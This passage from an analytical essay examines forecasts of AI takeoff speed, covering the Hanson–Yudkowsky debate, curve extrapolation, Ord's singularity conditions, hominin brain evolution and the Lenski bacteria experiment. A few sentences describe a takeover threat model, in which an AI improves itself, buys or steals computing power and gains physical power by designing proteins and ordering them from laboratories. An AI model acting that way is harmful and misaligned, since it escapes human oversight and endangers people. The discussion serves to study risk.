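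Yudkowsky objects to the outside view because everyone picks a different reference class. Hanson chose the transitions to farming and industry, and Kurzweil chose Moore's law. An online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have never come true. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis". He argues that people who disagree about causes can check each proposed cause against the evidence, but he knows of no way to settle which reference class is right.

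Yudkowsky draws support from the economist Robert Lucas, who made an argument close to Goodhart's in 1976. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Fed accepted higher inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the trade-off shifted. Lucas concluded that economists should model the decisions that produce such a relation, because the relation may not hold when policy changes. For AI, Yudkowsky similarly wants a model of how thinking produces technology, one that would still hold if the thinkers changed.

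Hanson argues that new concepts are easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar problems before applying them to distant ones. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he denies that he believes in one true analogy and calls past transitions a "useful if weak" guide. He relies mainly on the economics of growth, whose concepts researchers have tested against many cases. He says dozens of factors have affected growth over the last few million years, but overall growth has jumped only three times. He would treat AI's ability to redesign minds as one more factor unless the growth literature gave him a reason to think it exceptional.

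His main example in the debate was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without coming close to dominating anything. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools didn't help people build further tools fast enough to sustain the loop. That may be right, but he explained the failure only after it happened. To predict which loops will take off, his theory needs a way to measure their strength beforehand.

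Hanson also checked the theory against history. If changes to the optimiser matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but Hanson's estimates of past growth show three increases of similar size. He added that writing could hardly have caused the shift to farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little for agriculture. The estimates for the distant past are too poor to refute Yudkowsky, but they don't support his ranking of innovations.

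The weak inside view has no established record either. In his exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky struggled to name a past case in which a causal argument had clashed with a trend. In his dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, a character worries that any software manager could escape an unwelcome forecast by calling the project unique, and is told that such managers are fools. But the dialogue also allows that an outside view can be a poor estimate and still the best available, which is close to Hanson's position.

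In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Liron Shapira, who shares Yudkowsky's fears about AI, takes the objection further. Hanson had predicted from past eras that the next economic transition would last about a decade. Shapira asks whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth. People would answer by working out the effects of the blast, and nobody would say no on the grounds that economic transitions have always taken longer than a few minutes. He thinks a forecaster can tell that the trend is irrelevant to the bomb only by first reasoning about causes, and that Hanson has no separate rule for when the trend applies.

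Hanson answered in the comments that Shapira offered "no other basis for estimating such rates". Both criticisms are valid. Choosing a reference class requires a causal judgement about which cases are alike, and Shapira's own causal argument, that simple designs for extremely capable planners probably exist, provides no estimate of how long it will take to find one.

### What a fast takeoff still has to show

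If no past curve applies, history cannot support either a fast or a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky could not then cite Roodman's hyperbola or the doubling of chip speeds as evidence, and in the debate he mostly didn't. The fixed-optimiser argument implies that better optimisers would speed up progress, but it does not show that AI would go from modest to overwhelming in weeks. Even if research ran ten times faster, it could still take years to produce an overwhelming advantage.

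Yudkowsky's faster version needs further premises. An AI must be able to make large gains by improving its software or by using computing power it can obtain quickly, without waiting for new factories. It must keep finding such gains until it is far more capable than people. It must also be able to turn that ability into power in the physical world, which he suggests it could do by designing proteins and ordering them from laboratories.

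These are claims about causes, but Yudkowsky uses history to support them, including the evolution of human brains and progress in computer chess. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. By Yudkowsky's figures, Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion. This is good evidence that there can be a lot of room to improve software without better hardware. But people wrote both programs, and both only play chess, so it is not evidence about how fast an AI would find such improvements, or how many there would be in less specialised systems.

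He therefore accepts that past records can inform estimates of separate parts of the process, such as the gain from better software, but he argues that the overall curve of technology against time cannot simply be extended. On this view, most of the disagreement about speed depends on the size of the returns.

### Scoring the 2008 predictions

About fifteen years after the debate, a reader went back through it and scored the predictions on which good evidence had come in. The clearest verdicts were:

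| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Who was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Which would come first, software simulations of scanned brains or AI written by programmers? | Simulations, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI systems easily share knowledge and improvements? | Yes, as designs became more alike | No | Hanson |
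| Would progress depend more on computing power or on new algorithms? | Computing power | Algorithms | Hanson |

The last of these mattered most. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. In the following decade, developers made much of their progress by training far larger networks, and the computing power used for training doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020. The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better overall and that his preference for tested concepts had held up well.

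Other readers disputed the verdicts. One sided with Yudkowsky on sharing, because developers mostly train new systems from scratch instead of reusing old ones. Another argued that the transformer design would have advanced AI a long way even on 2008 hardware, so the value of computing power depended on having the right algorithm. In another comment, a reader took Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc to mean that he expected each skill to need its own engineering, in which case the success of general-purpose networks would count against him. The reviewer also left some questions open, including how much AI would need to learn from people. AlphaGo's successor mastered Go without studying human games, but language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

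We can learn little from the scoring about the fixed-optimiser argument, because none of these predictions concerned an AI that had taken over its own improvement. But the result on computing power is relevant to Yudkowsky's fastest scenario. If large gains require a lot more hardware, an AI could not improve much by rewriting its code on a machine in someone's basement. It would have to buy, steal or build more computing power, which would take longer and be easier to notice.

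## What a fitted curve says outside its observed range

Yudkowsky objects to extending a curve past a change in the process that produced it. Extremal Goodhart is a wider problem, because a fitted relation can also fail at high values when the process behind it stays the same. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation, estimating between observed values, and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, estimating beyond them. The comparison fits growth fairly exactly, because records of how fast A grew between two levels are evidence about the growth equation between those levels. To forecast growth at higher levels, we also have to assume a form for the equation that the records do not supply.

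### Why early data do not reveal a ceiling

The effect of a ceiling is easiest to see in this form of the logistic equation:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

The term in brackets is the growth rate as a fraction of what it would be with no ceiling. When A is one sixteenth of K, four doublings below the ceiling, that fraction is 15/16, so growth is only about 6% slower than exponential.

| Level of A | Doublings below the ceiling | Shortfall in growth rate |
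|---|---|---|
| K/1,024 | 10 | 0.1% |
| K/64 | 6 | 1.6% |
| K/16 | 4 | 6% |
| K/4 | 2 | 25% |
| K/2 | 1 | 50% |

A's level is no more informative than its growth rate, because both fall below those of the original exponential by the same percentage. Yearly shocks of 15%, the figure in the earlier solar-panel example, would hide a gap of 6%. But if the doubling time is seven months, the gap grows from 6% to 50% in a little over two years.

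Better measurement would not always help. Three perfect measurements would determine a true logistic curve, because its slowdown begins at once, however faintly. But *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes S-curves that are exactly exponential until half their ceiling. Two such curves with ceilings of 2 and 5 are identical up to a level of 1, so even infinitely many perfect measurements below that level would be consistent with both. The paper also simulates two epidemics that differ in people's immunity and incubation periods, and their case counts match for 18 days before diverging sharply.

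Even when growth is truly logistic, its ceiling is hard to estimate from noisy, incomplete data. In simulations in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), measurements from the early and middle parts of the curve gave a good estimate of the growth rate but left an extremely wide range for the ceiling. In *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the 2015–16 Zika outbreaks in Brazil, estimates of the final number of cases stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

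The errors also tend to be underestimates. According to Sandberg and colleagues, S-curves fitted before the midpoint tend to bend close to the present and level off at about twice the current value. One forecast from July 2020 put total COVID-19 infections worldwide at 14.12 million, and by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, include similar advice from the forecaster Theodore Modis. He recommends doubting any ceiling estimated before the midpoint, because 35,000 fits to simulated data showed that such estimates tend to be too low. Sandberg's group suggests treating these early estimates as lower bounds, unless there is reason to think the slowdown sets in unusually early.

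### An AI plateau that did not arrive

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% reliability. METR had found that these horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019. The fitted curve has its midpoint on 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint appeared, and the paper concludes that a plateau might be near.

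OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the exponential trend on the day the preprint came out, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators*. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts this episode first in a list of plateaus predicted too soon. The list also includes repeated official forecasts that solar installations would level off and United Nations projections that falling birth rates would flatten.

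An S-curve fit tends to put the midpoint close to the present anyway, and the fitting method probably contributed too. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself rather than percentage errors. At METR's pace, horizons grew roughly 3,000-fold between the first model and the last, so errors on the early models had almost no effect on the fit, and the result depended on the latest few.

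They acknowledged that data alone could not rule out either curve. They also proposed a mechanism in which a model's ability is the product of its base ability and its trained reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They proved that a product of staggered S-curves can look exponential until the last component levels off. Forecasts from this mechanism hardly differed from METR's until July 2026, so the February releases are much stronger evidence against the single S-curve than against the mechanism. If the mechanism is right, exponential progress lasts as long as breakthroughs keep coming, and no curve fitted to past horizons can predict breakthroughs.

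### When the process changes

So far the process has stayed the same. The causal version of the objection rests on the argument that Yudkowsky borrowed from Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), that fitted relations shift when somebody changes what lies behind them. Economists of the time forecast with equations of this kind:

next state = F(current state, policy, θ, random shock)

Economists estimated the parameters θ from past data, then varied the policy while holding θ fixed. But θ summarises people's decisions, which depend on what they expect the government to do, so changing the policy rule changes θ.

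Suppose a baker sees the price of bread rise. If people want more bread, baking more will pay, but if all prices are rising, it will not. In Lucas's model, sellers judge between the two explanations by how much each kind of price has varied in the past. A surprise rise in the general price level then increases output in proportion to

τ²/(σ² + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² the variance of the general price level. If the two are equal, the factor is one half. If the government tries to raise output with bursts of inflation, and σ² becomes nine times τ², the factor falls to one tenth. More data from the calm years would only have made the old estimate look more secure.

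Research on AI has a similar structure. In Bloom and colleagues' equation, growth depends on research effort and on two parameters, α (the overall productivity of research) and β (how steeply returns fall). Economists estimated both from research done by people. Once AI does the research, effort depends on the level of technology, but α and β may change too. Returns could fall less steeply because AI learns quickly, or more steeply because its copies are similar to one another. The earlier calculation that p = 2 − β changed the supply of researchers but kept the human value of β, which is the kind of step Lucas warned about, whether p is above or below 1.

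The parallel is incomplete because Lucas's argument works through people's expectations, though he noted that parameters also drift for other reasons, including technological change. A fitted parameter may still depend on something that has so far stayed fixed, but how strongly it does is an empirical question. Nor can one assume that a change in conditions will break every fitted relation at once. Blanchard's *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation* examined the US Federal Reserve's policy change of October 1979. It found substantial evidence that the change directly affected the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates, but little evidence that it directly affected the trade-off between inflation and unemployment, at least until 1982.

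Lucas also explained why a good forecasting record can mislead. Forecasters kept revising their estimates of θ, so they could predict the next few quarters well even while θ drifted, but that success was no evidence about what would happen under a different policy. Similarly, accurate year-ahead forecasts of AI progress are good evidence about next year, but much weaker evidence about what happens once AI does most of the research. If AI takes over research gradually, forecasters who keep updating their estimates may still predict progress well for a while.

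### Which growth equations reach infinity

Even if nothing about the process changes, an estimate of p covers only the levels of A at which someone measured it. Ord works out how much this matters by replacing kA^p with a general function f:

dA/dt = f(A)

At level A, growth has speed f(A), so a small gain dA takes time dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the date at which A becomes infinite, counted from a starting level A₀:

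t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A reaches infinity only if the integral is finite, and the integral's value is the time this takes. Ord calls a finite integral the blow-up condition, and calls growth that meets it singular. Whether the integral is finite or infinite, f has to stay above zero, or growth would stop. For f(A) = A^1.5, starting from A = 1, the integral is 2, which is when the p = 1.5 column in the opening section became infinite.

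In the family kA^p, every curve that grows faster than an exponential is also singular. Outside that family, the two properties can come apart. Ord's main example is f(A) = A log A. The table compares it with exponential growth (p = 1) and hyperbolic growth (p = 2), starting each from A = 2.72 with k = 1:

| Level reached | Time if f = A | Time if f = A log A | Time if f = A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
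| One million | 12.8 | 2.63 | 0.37 |
| 10^100 | 229 | 5.44 | 0.37 |
| Infinity | never | never | 0.37 |

The middle curve could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the total, because they benefit a little from one another's work. Only a narrow range of equations like these produces this curve. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 makes A reach infinity in a finite time, while modest duplication of effort could make its growth slower than exponential.

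### How long each round takes

The zone becomes much wider once the model accounts for the time improvements take. An AI system has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the length of each such cycle the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

Suppose each round adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over the first five rounds. The continuous equation dA/dt = A² reaches infinity by the end of the first round. If each round takes six months, A takes two and a half years to pass three million. It is still finite at any later date, however large the gain per round, because only a finite number of rounds fit before that date.

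For A to reach infinity, the rounds have to shorten fast enough for their lengths to add up to a finite total. Halving the length each round is fast enough, as in Solomonoff's example. Lengths of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink too slowly, so their sum grows without limit, although more than 12,000 such rounds would fit into ten years if the first took a year.

Ord's Singularity Theorem combines the two requirements. A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. A surplus on one requirement can't make up for a shortfall on the other, as his two examples show:

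| Length of round n | Gain in each round | Does A reach infinity at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | A multiplied by 2^A | No, because the times add up to infinity |
| 1/n^1.01 | 1/n added to A | Yes, because the times have a finite sum and the gains do not |

If the first round takes one year and A starts at 1, then in the example that never reaches infinity, A has 620 digits after just over two years. In the example that does reach infinity, A has gained only about 516 after a century, then reaches infinity seven months later. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to how soon it becomes dangerous. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

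He thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making equipment takes decades, and improving pretraining takes months. An AI can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly if the underlying AI model stays the same. Once the growth model includes generation time, he regards growth that is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time as the default.

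### What measured returns leave open

All of these conditions depend on the whole course of the process, including levels of A that nobody has reached. Returns measured over a finite range therefore can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless we assume a form for the equation.

Suppose f(A) = A^1.5 until A reaches 1,000, after which A grows at a constant percentage rate. Someone who measured p below 1,000 would get 1.5 and predict that A reaches infinity at t = 2, but it never does. Now suppose f(A) = A^0.5 until A reaches 100, after which f(A) = A²/1,000. A sceptic who measured p below 100 would get 0.5 and could reasonably predict that the percentage growth rate would keep falling, but A reaches infinity at t = 28.

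Rising growth rates don't prove that a curve will reach infinity in a finite time. Ord considers a measure of AI, A, that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. A forecaster used to the standard equation would take this for a hyperbola, but the same pattern could continue indefinitely without A becoming infinite. A would still grow about 310-fold in the first year.

Ord treats a measured p above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a p below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also look at how p has been changing and how far generation times could fall. Measurements of intelligence are rough, and small differences in p near 1 lead to very different outcomes, so a measured value close to 1 would be weak evidence either way.

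A takeoff doesn't have to reach infinity, so the negative result has a limited scope. In the first of the two invented cases, A rose 1,000-fold before the prediction failed. To judge whether AI could go from human level to far beyond it, we need to know the returns over that range, and recent measurements are more relevant to the start of the range than to the end. Believers and sceptics both go beyond their evidence when they use a measured p to predict where the process will stop.

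### An explosion with limits

Since nobody expects literal infinity, Ord also sketches an explosion that meets limits on the way. He assumes that each round improves AI by a fixed proportion, and that rounds cannot become shorter than some minimum:

| Phase | What happens | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Human research | People do the work at a steady pace | Exponential |
| Handover | AI does more of the work and rounds get shorter | Faster than exponential |
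| Full automation | Rounds are as short as they can be | A much steeper exponential |
| Saturation | AI approaches a ceiling | Logistic |

For example, suppose that each round raises A by 50%. The first round takes twelve months, and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Rounds keep getting shorter for 24 rounds, or a little over nine years, during which A rises about 17,000-fold. After that, A grows about 130-fold a year. A model without the minimum would match this growth for the first nine years but predict that A becomes infinite at the end of year ten, when it would be about 650,000 times its starting level.

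The ceiling might be well below the limits of intelligence. Ord suggests that progress could stop at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, or because of weaknesses in the AI that began the process. There would also be little sign of the ceiling during the steep exponential. If A grew at 50% a month, its growth would still be only 6% below trend less than seven months before it reached half its ceiling.

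### When a curve deserves trust

Every prediction goes beyond its data, so people who reject a forecast for that reason would have to reject all forecasts, including their own. Still, some extrapolations are safer than others, and knowing what produces the curve helps show which.

Mosquito numbers in Brazil drop sharply from May each year, so the Zika researchers could judge that the outbreak would probably turn before then, without relying on the shape of the case curve. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of air speed records, where an engineer could have worked out that ramjets have a maximum speed of about 3,500 km/h. Sandberg and colleagues tested the use of such outside knowledge by estimating the ceiling of a simulated logistic curve from five noisy points before the midpoint, and repeating this 500 times. The true ceiling was 1, and their average estimate was 0.88 when they did not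 know the growth rate and 1.04 when they did. The test is a little generous, since they began by assuming that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range already centred on the right answer.

Knowing the mechanism behind a curve does not guarantee that the curve will continue. Forecasters who repeatedly predicted an imminent peak in world oil production knew that oil is finite, but they could not infer from this how much of it producers could profitably extract. Von Foerster's population curve also had a plausible mechanism, but it broke down when richer families had fewer children. A mechanism supports an extrapolation most when people can measure its parts separately from the curve and have reason to think it still operates at the levels in the forecast.

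A good way to check a curve with no known mechanism is to fit it to part of the data and see how well it predicts the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with several candidate curves for four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them. This is a better test than checking how closely a curve matches the points it was fitted to, which was all Ge and colleagues could do with their small dataset. But predicting held-out data only tests forecasts as far ahead as those data go.

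Astral Codex Ten suggests that if we knew nothing about the causes of a trend, we could use Lindy's law, which says that a trend will typically last about as long again as it already has. In the usual version, a trend that has lasted T years has a T/(T + x) chance of lasting at least x more. Dating the current era of AI progress from 2019 makes T about seven, which gives a 50% chance that the trend lasts at least another seven years and a 22% chance that it changes within two. The formula also gives a 5% chance that it changes within four and a half months and a 5% chance that it lasts more than another 133 years. The choice of 2019 is somewhat arbitrary, as the post admits, and a change could just as well be an acceleration as a slowdown.

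A critic who says only that exponentials always level off, or that trends break, has given a reason to widen a forecast in both directions but not to move its central estimate. The objection is more informative when the critic can point to something that stayed constant in the data, explain why it is about to change, and say which way growth will then move. A critic in Britain in 1971 could have done this with the banks' interest-rate gap, since the reform was public. For AI, we know that research is passing from people to machines, but the effect on growth depends on how quickly returns diminish and how much of the work AI cannot speed up.

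## Whether biological evolution supplies a base rate

Natural selection is the only process we know of that has produced general intelligence from scratch, so both sides of the takeoff debate look to it for evidence on how quickly returns diminish. They mostly argue about the last few million years, when one lineage of African apes acquired language and eventually sent people to the Moon, while its closest living relatives, the chimpanzees, did neither.

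### The growth of hominin brains

Hominins are humans and the extinct species more closely related to us than to chimpanzees. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the earliest hominins had brains of around 350 ml, a little smaller than those of today's great apes. About seven million years later, the average in our species reached 1,499 ml, and it has shrunk since.

Most of the growth in brain volume came late. In the 193 fossils covered by *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, brains stayed below or only slightly above 500 ml until about two million years ago. Growth clearly sped up after that, though the rates are uncertain. A rough calculation from a few points gives a doubling time of about ten million years before that date and about 1.3 million years after it.

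Researchers disagree about how smoothly hominin brain size increased. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* describes a gradual trend with large steps about 1.9 million and 100,000 years ago. The earlier step was an 80% increase that came with *Homo erectus*. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* reports that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in later species. How smooth the increase looks depends partly on how researchers sort a small number of skulls into species.

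Brain size is also an imperfect measure of ability. *Homo floresiensis*, a human species about a metre tall from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of only about 430 ml. It still made sophisticated tools, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

### Inferring returns from brain size

Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to infer how much intelligence a fourfold increase in hardware produces from the fact that human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. He takes the growth of hominin brains as evidence that extra brain tissue became more worthwhile, probably because its wiring improved. He argues that if simply enlarging an early hominin's brain had been enough to make a human, humans would have evolved much sooner, because selection can change the size of an organ quickly.

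Yudkowsky starts from the fact that the human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, which could instead go to the immune system or muscle. Selection should settle on a balance in which the last unit of energy spent on each organ adds about the same number of surviving offspring. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19% of the energy, and more thinking had little further value, brains would shrink and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. Hominin brains grew, so better wiring must have raised the value of additional tissue, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light. Yudkowsky concedes that he can infer the direction of the change from this but very little about its size.

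He also compares how long the improvements took. By his dates, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early small-brained hominin, from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If each gain in intelligence had required ten times as much evolution as the one before, the second interval should have been much longer than the first.

One objection is that selection for intelligence probably intensified, so the shorter interval could contain more evolution. Yudkowsky answers with two standard results from population genetics. In a population of N individuals, a new mutation that raises fitness (the expected number of surviving offspring) by a fraction s has

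chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2s

time it takes to spread ≈ 2 ln(N)/s generations

In a population of half a million, a mutation with a 3% fitness advantage has a 6% chance of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 875 generations. If the advantage is only 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the spread takes about 8,750 generations. If the benefit of each successive improvement had fallen steeply, brain evolution would have almost stopped.

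However, the formulas concern offspring rather than ability, which is the subject of the takeoff debate. If hominins competed to mate with whoever seemed cleverest, a tiny gain in intelligence could have brought a large gain in offspring. Yudkowsky accepts that such competition would weaken his inference. The fossils are good evidence against a rule that each equal gain in intelligence always needs exponentially more hardware, since a fourfold increase in brain size was enough when the wiring improved too. But they cannot show how much of the gain came from size and how much from wiring, which an AI forecaster would need to know.

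### What evolution was selecting for

In his 2021 response to Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds, Yudkowsky used chimpanzees as a counterexample to gradualism. They have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech", as he put it, but nothing close to 10% of our effect on the world.

Christiano had already replied to this argument in the essay, in a passage that the post *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)...* quotes. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, design technology or build on one another's knowledge. Simple changes may have been available that would have made them much better at all of these, but selection did not favour those changes until circumstances made them advantageous. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the beginning, so Christiano expects them to make such changes early, while their systems are still weak,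 and usefulness to rise steadily as a result. On his view, evolution also made steady progress on what it was selecting for, and the jump appeared only on a measure it was not selecting for.

He added that the human case should shift our beliefs only by a limited amount. Suppose that intelligence normally improves smoothly when somebody aims for it, but that evolution, which optimizes for something different, would still have produced a jump like ours one time in five. Under the rival theory, that intelligence is inherently jumpy, the probability of the jump is at most 100%. Observing the jump therefore multiplies the odds of the rival theory by at most five, so someone who gave it a 10% chance beforehand should end at no more than 36%.

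Yudkowsky responded that explanations devised to excuse a few awkward cases often have a low prior probability. He also argued that the jump in human abilities shows what kinds of design are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so if humans gained so many abilities at once, a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must open up a huge range of tasks. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could also design nuclear plants. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less here than their tone suggests, since Yudkowsky granted that the curve should look somewhat different when designers aim for generality.

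The post about chimpanzees divides Christiano's reply into two claims. It gives a 50% probability to the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favoured culture all along, and 30% to the claim that AI developers will continually pursue whatever makes their systems more capable. A commenter pointed out that the reply needs both claims to be true, which leaves it only about a 15% chance of being right, and asked why the author had moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff. The author answered that each extra layer of argument makes it less likely that people are still discussing the right question. That is a sensible reason for caution, and the probabilities were guesses.

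The first claim depends partly on how culture works. The post cites research by Lewis and Laland on how reliably individuals copy one another. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten learners on average before somebody gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through about twenty, and at 99% about a hundred. Slow, steady improvements in memory or attention could therefore have made culture much more valuable over a short period, even if evolution had been selecting for culture throughout.

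There is also a good reason evolution might have missed a useful change, since language is no use to a speaker without a listener and selection acts mainly on individuals. The post's author found the two explanations about equally likely. In the comments, Rohin Shah defended Christiano with the example of a physicist who learns abstract algebra to understand relativity. Years of physics make the algebra easy, so anyone who tracked only the physicist's algebra would see a sudden leap, even though the physicist was learning as usual.

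Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what happens when a faster process takes over from a slower one. Christiano expects AI to overtake human researchers when the two become equally fast, and he would expect culture to have overtaken genetic evolution in the same way. Yudkowsky asked when in hominin history that had happened, and Christiano did not offer a date. Fossils and stone tools are probably too sparse to provide one.

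### Culture and AI training

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) discusses why the human jump was so large. He starts from the fact that animals learn far faster within a lifetime than their species evolves. In most species, however, when an individual dies, nearly everything it has learned is lost, and evolution can pass on only a slight change in the genes.

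Pope roughly estimates how much this wastes. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, it would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. On this account, human brains had been improving smoothly for a long time, and progress took off once people could pass on a meaningful share of what they knew, without their brains having to become dramatically better at learning.

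Pope thinks AI has no comparable reserve of wasted learning. Developers put most of their computing power into a single large training run, rather than training millions of small models, deleting them all and making one minor adjustment before starting again. The model also learns from writing that people have accumulated over centuries. Developers do train each new model from scratch, but if each uses ten times as much computing power as the last, all its predecessors together used only about 11% as much as it does. Inheriting everything they had learned would therefore save very little.

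This is a strong objection to treating the size of the human jump as a forecast for AI, but it is weaker as an explanation of human history. Other animals also learn by imitating their parents, so some knowledge already passed between generations, and nobody knows how much of our success came from passing on more of it and how much from fire, language or larger groups. Yudkowsky had discussed a similar idea in 2013, that humans made a one-time gain by crossing a threshold of communication. He replied that a species as young as ours may be only slightly past the threshold, and that AI systems that could copy skills perfectly between themselves would be much further past it. He accepted, though, that the first step across might have brought most of the benefit.

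Pope still thinks a fast takeoff could happen if AI contributes to AI research or if AI systems start gathering their own training data, though he expects both to cause a smaller jump than human culture did. His argument removes a piece of evidence for a fast takeoff but is not evidence that takeoff will be slow.

### Sixty thousand generations of bacteria

The hominin record consists of only a few hundred skulls and relies heavily on inference, so the best source for a detailed curve of evolutionary progress is an experiment on bacteria. The biologist Richard Lenski began it in 1988 with 12 populations of *E. coli*, all descended from one ancestral strain. Every day, his laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh liquid with a limited supply of sugar. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples,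 which they can later thaw and grow in competition with other generations. Fitness in this experiment is the growth rate of one strain divided by that of its competitor.

In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two curves with the fitness of these populations over 50,000 generations. Both curves slow down, but only one has a ceiling:

w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4,431)

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

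Here w is average fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. The first curve cannot rise above 1.70. Biologists call it hyperbolic, but it levels off, unlike the hyperbolic growth in forecasts of a takeoff. The second is a power law, which rises ever more slowly but never levels off.

| Generations | Curve with a ceiling | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
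| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| 1 million | 1.70 | 2.25 |
| 1 billion | 1.70 | 4.34 |

The two curves are within about 2% of each other at 10,000 and 20,000 generations. Both fitted the data well, but the power law fitted much better. When the researchers fitted each curve to only the early data, such as the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted later fitness accurately, while the curve with a ceiling consistently predicted too little improvement. People also make this error when they fit S-curves to early data.

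A further test used data that did not exist when the curves were fitted. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations:

| Generations | Gain predicted with a ceiling | Gain predicted by the power law | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
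| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

Even the power law predicted slightly too little improvement. Improvement clearly slowed over the whole experiment but not between the last two periods, though with only nine populations and such small gains this may be noise. The bacteria were still improving after about 25 years in an unchanging environment, although no finite experiment can prove that improvement has no limit.

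The power law satisfies the growth equation with p at about −9.5, far below the −1.4 implied by the figures for the American economy. Each doubling of fitness would make further gains about 740 times slower. As with chess ratings, though, the number depends on the scale used. While the ancestor doubles five times, becoming 32 times as numerous, a strain with a fitness of 1.7 doubles 8.5 times, becoming about 360 times as numerous, so gains that look small as growth rates can decide which strain survives.

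### Why the bacteria slowed down

Part of the usual explanation is diminishing-returns epistasis. Epistasis means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. In the diminishing-returns form, a beneficial mutation helps a fit organism less than an unfit one. A mutation that speeds up sugar intake, for instance, might be worth little once something else limits growth. The other part is competition between lineages. Bacteria cannot combine their mutations by mating, so when two lineages each acquire a different good mutation, one lineage usually drives out the other, and the losing lineage's mutation disappears. Wiser and his co-authors showed that a simple model with both features produces a power law.

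However, the shape of the curve is weak evidence for this mechanism. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) reports that a slowing fitness curve is barely enough on its own to distinguish between competing models, including some in which mutations do not interact directly. A population's fitness gains could also slow simply because it had used up the best mutations, as with the fish in Thorstad's pond. The cause of a similar slowdown in AI research would be hard to identify for the same reason.

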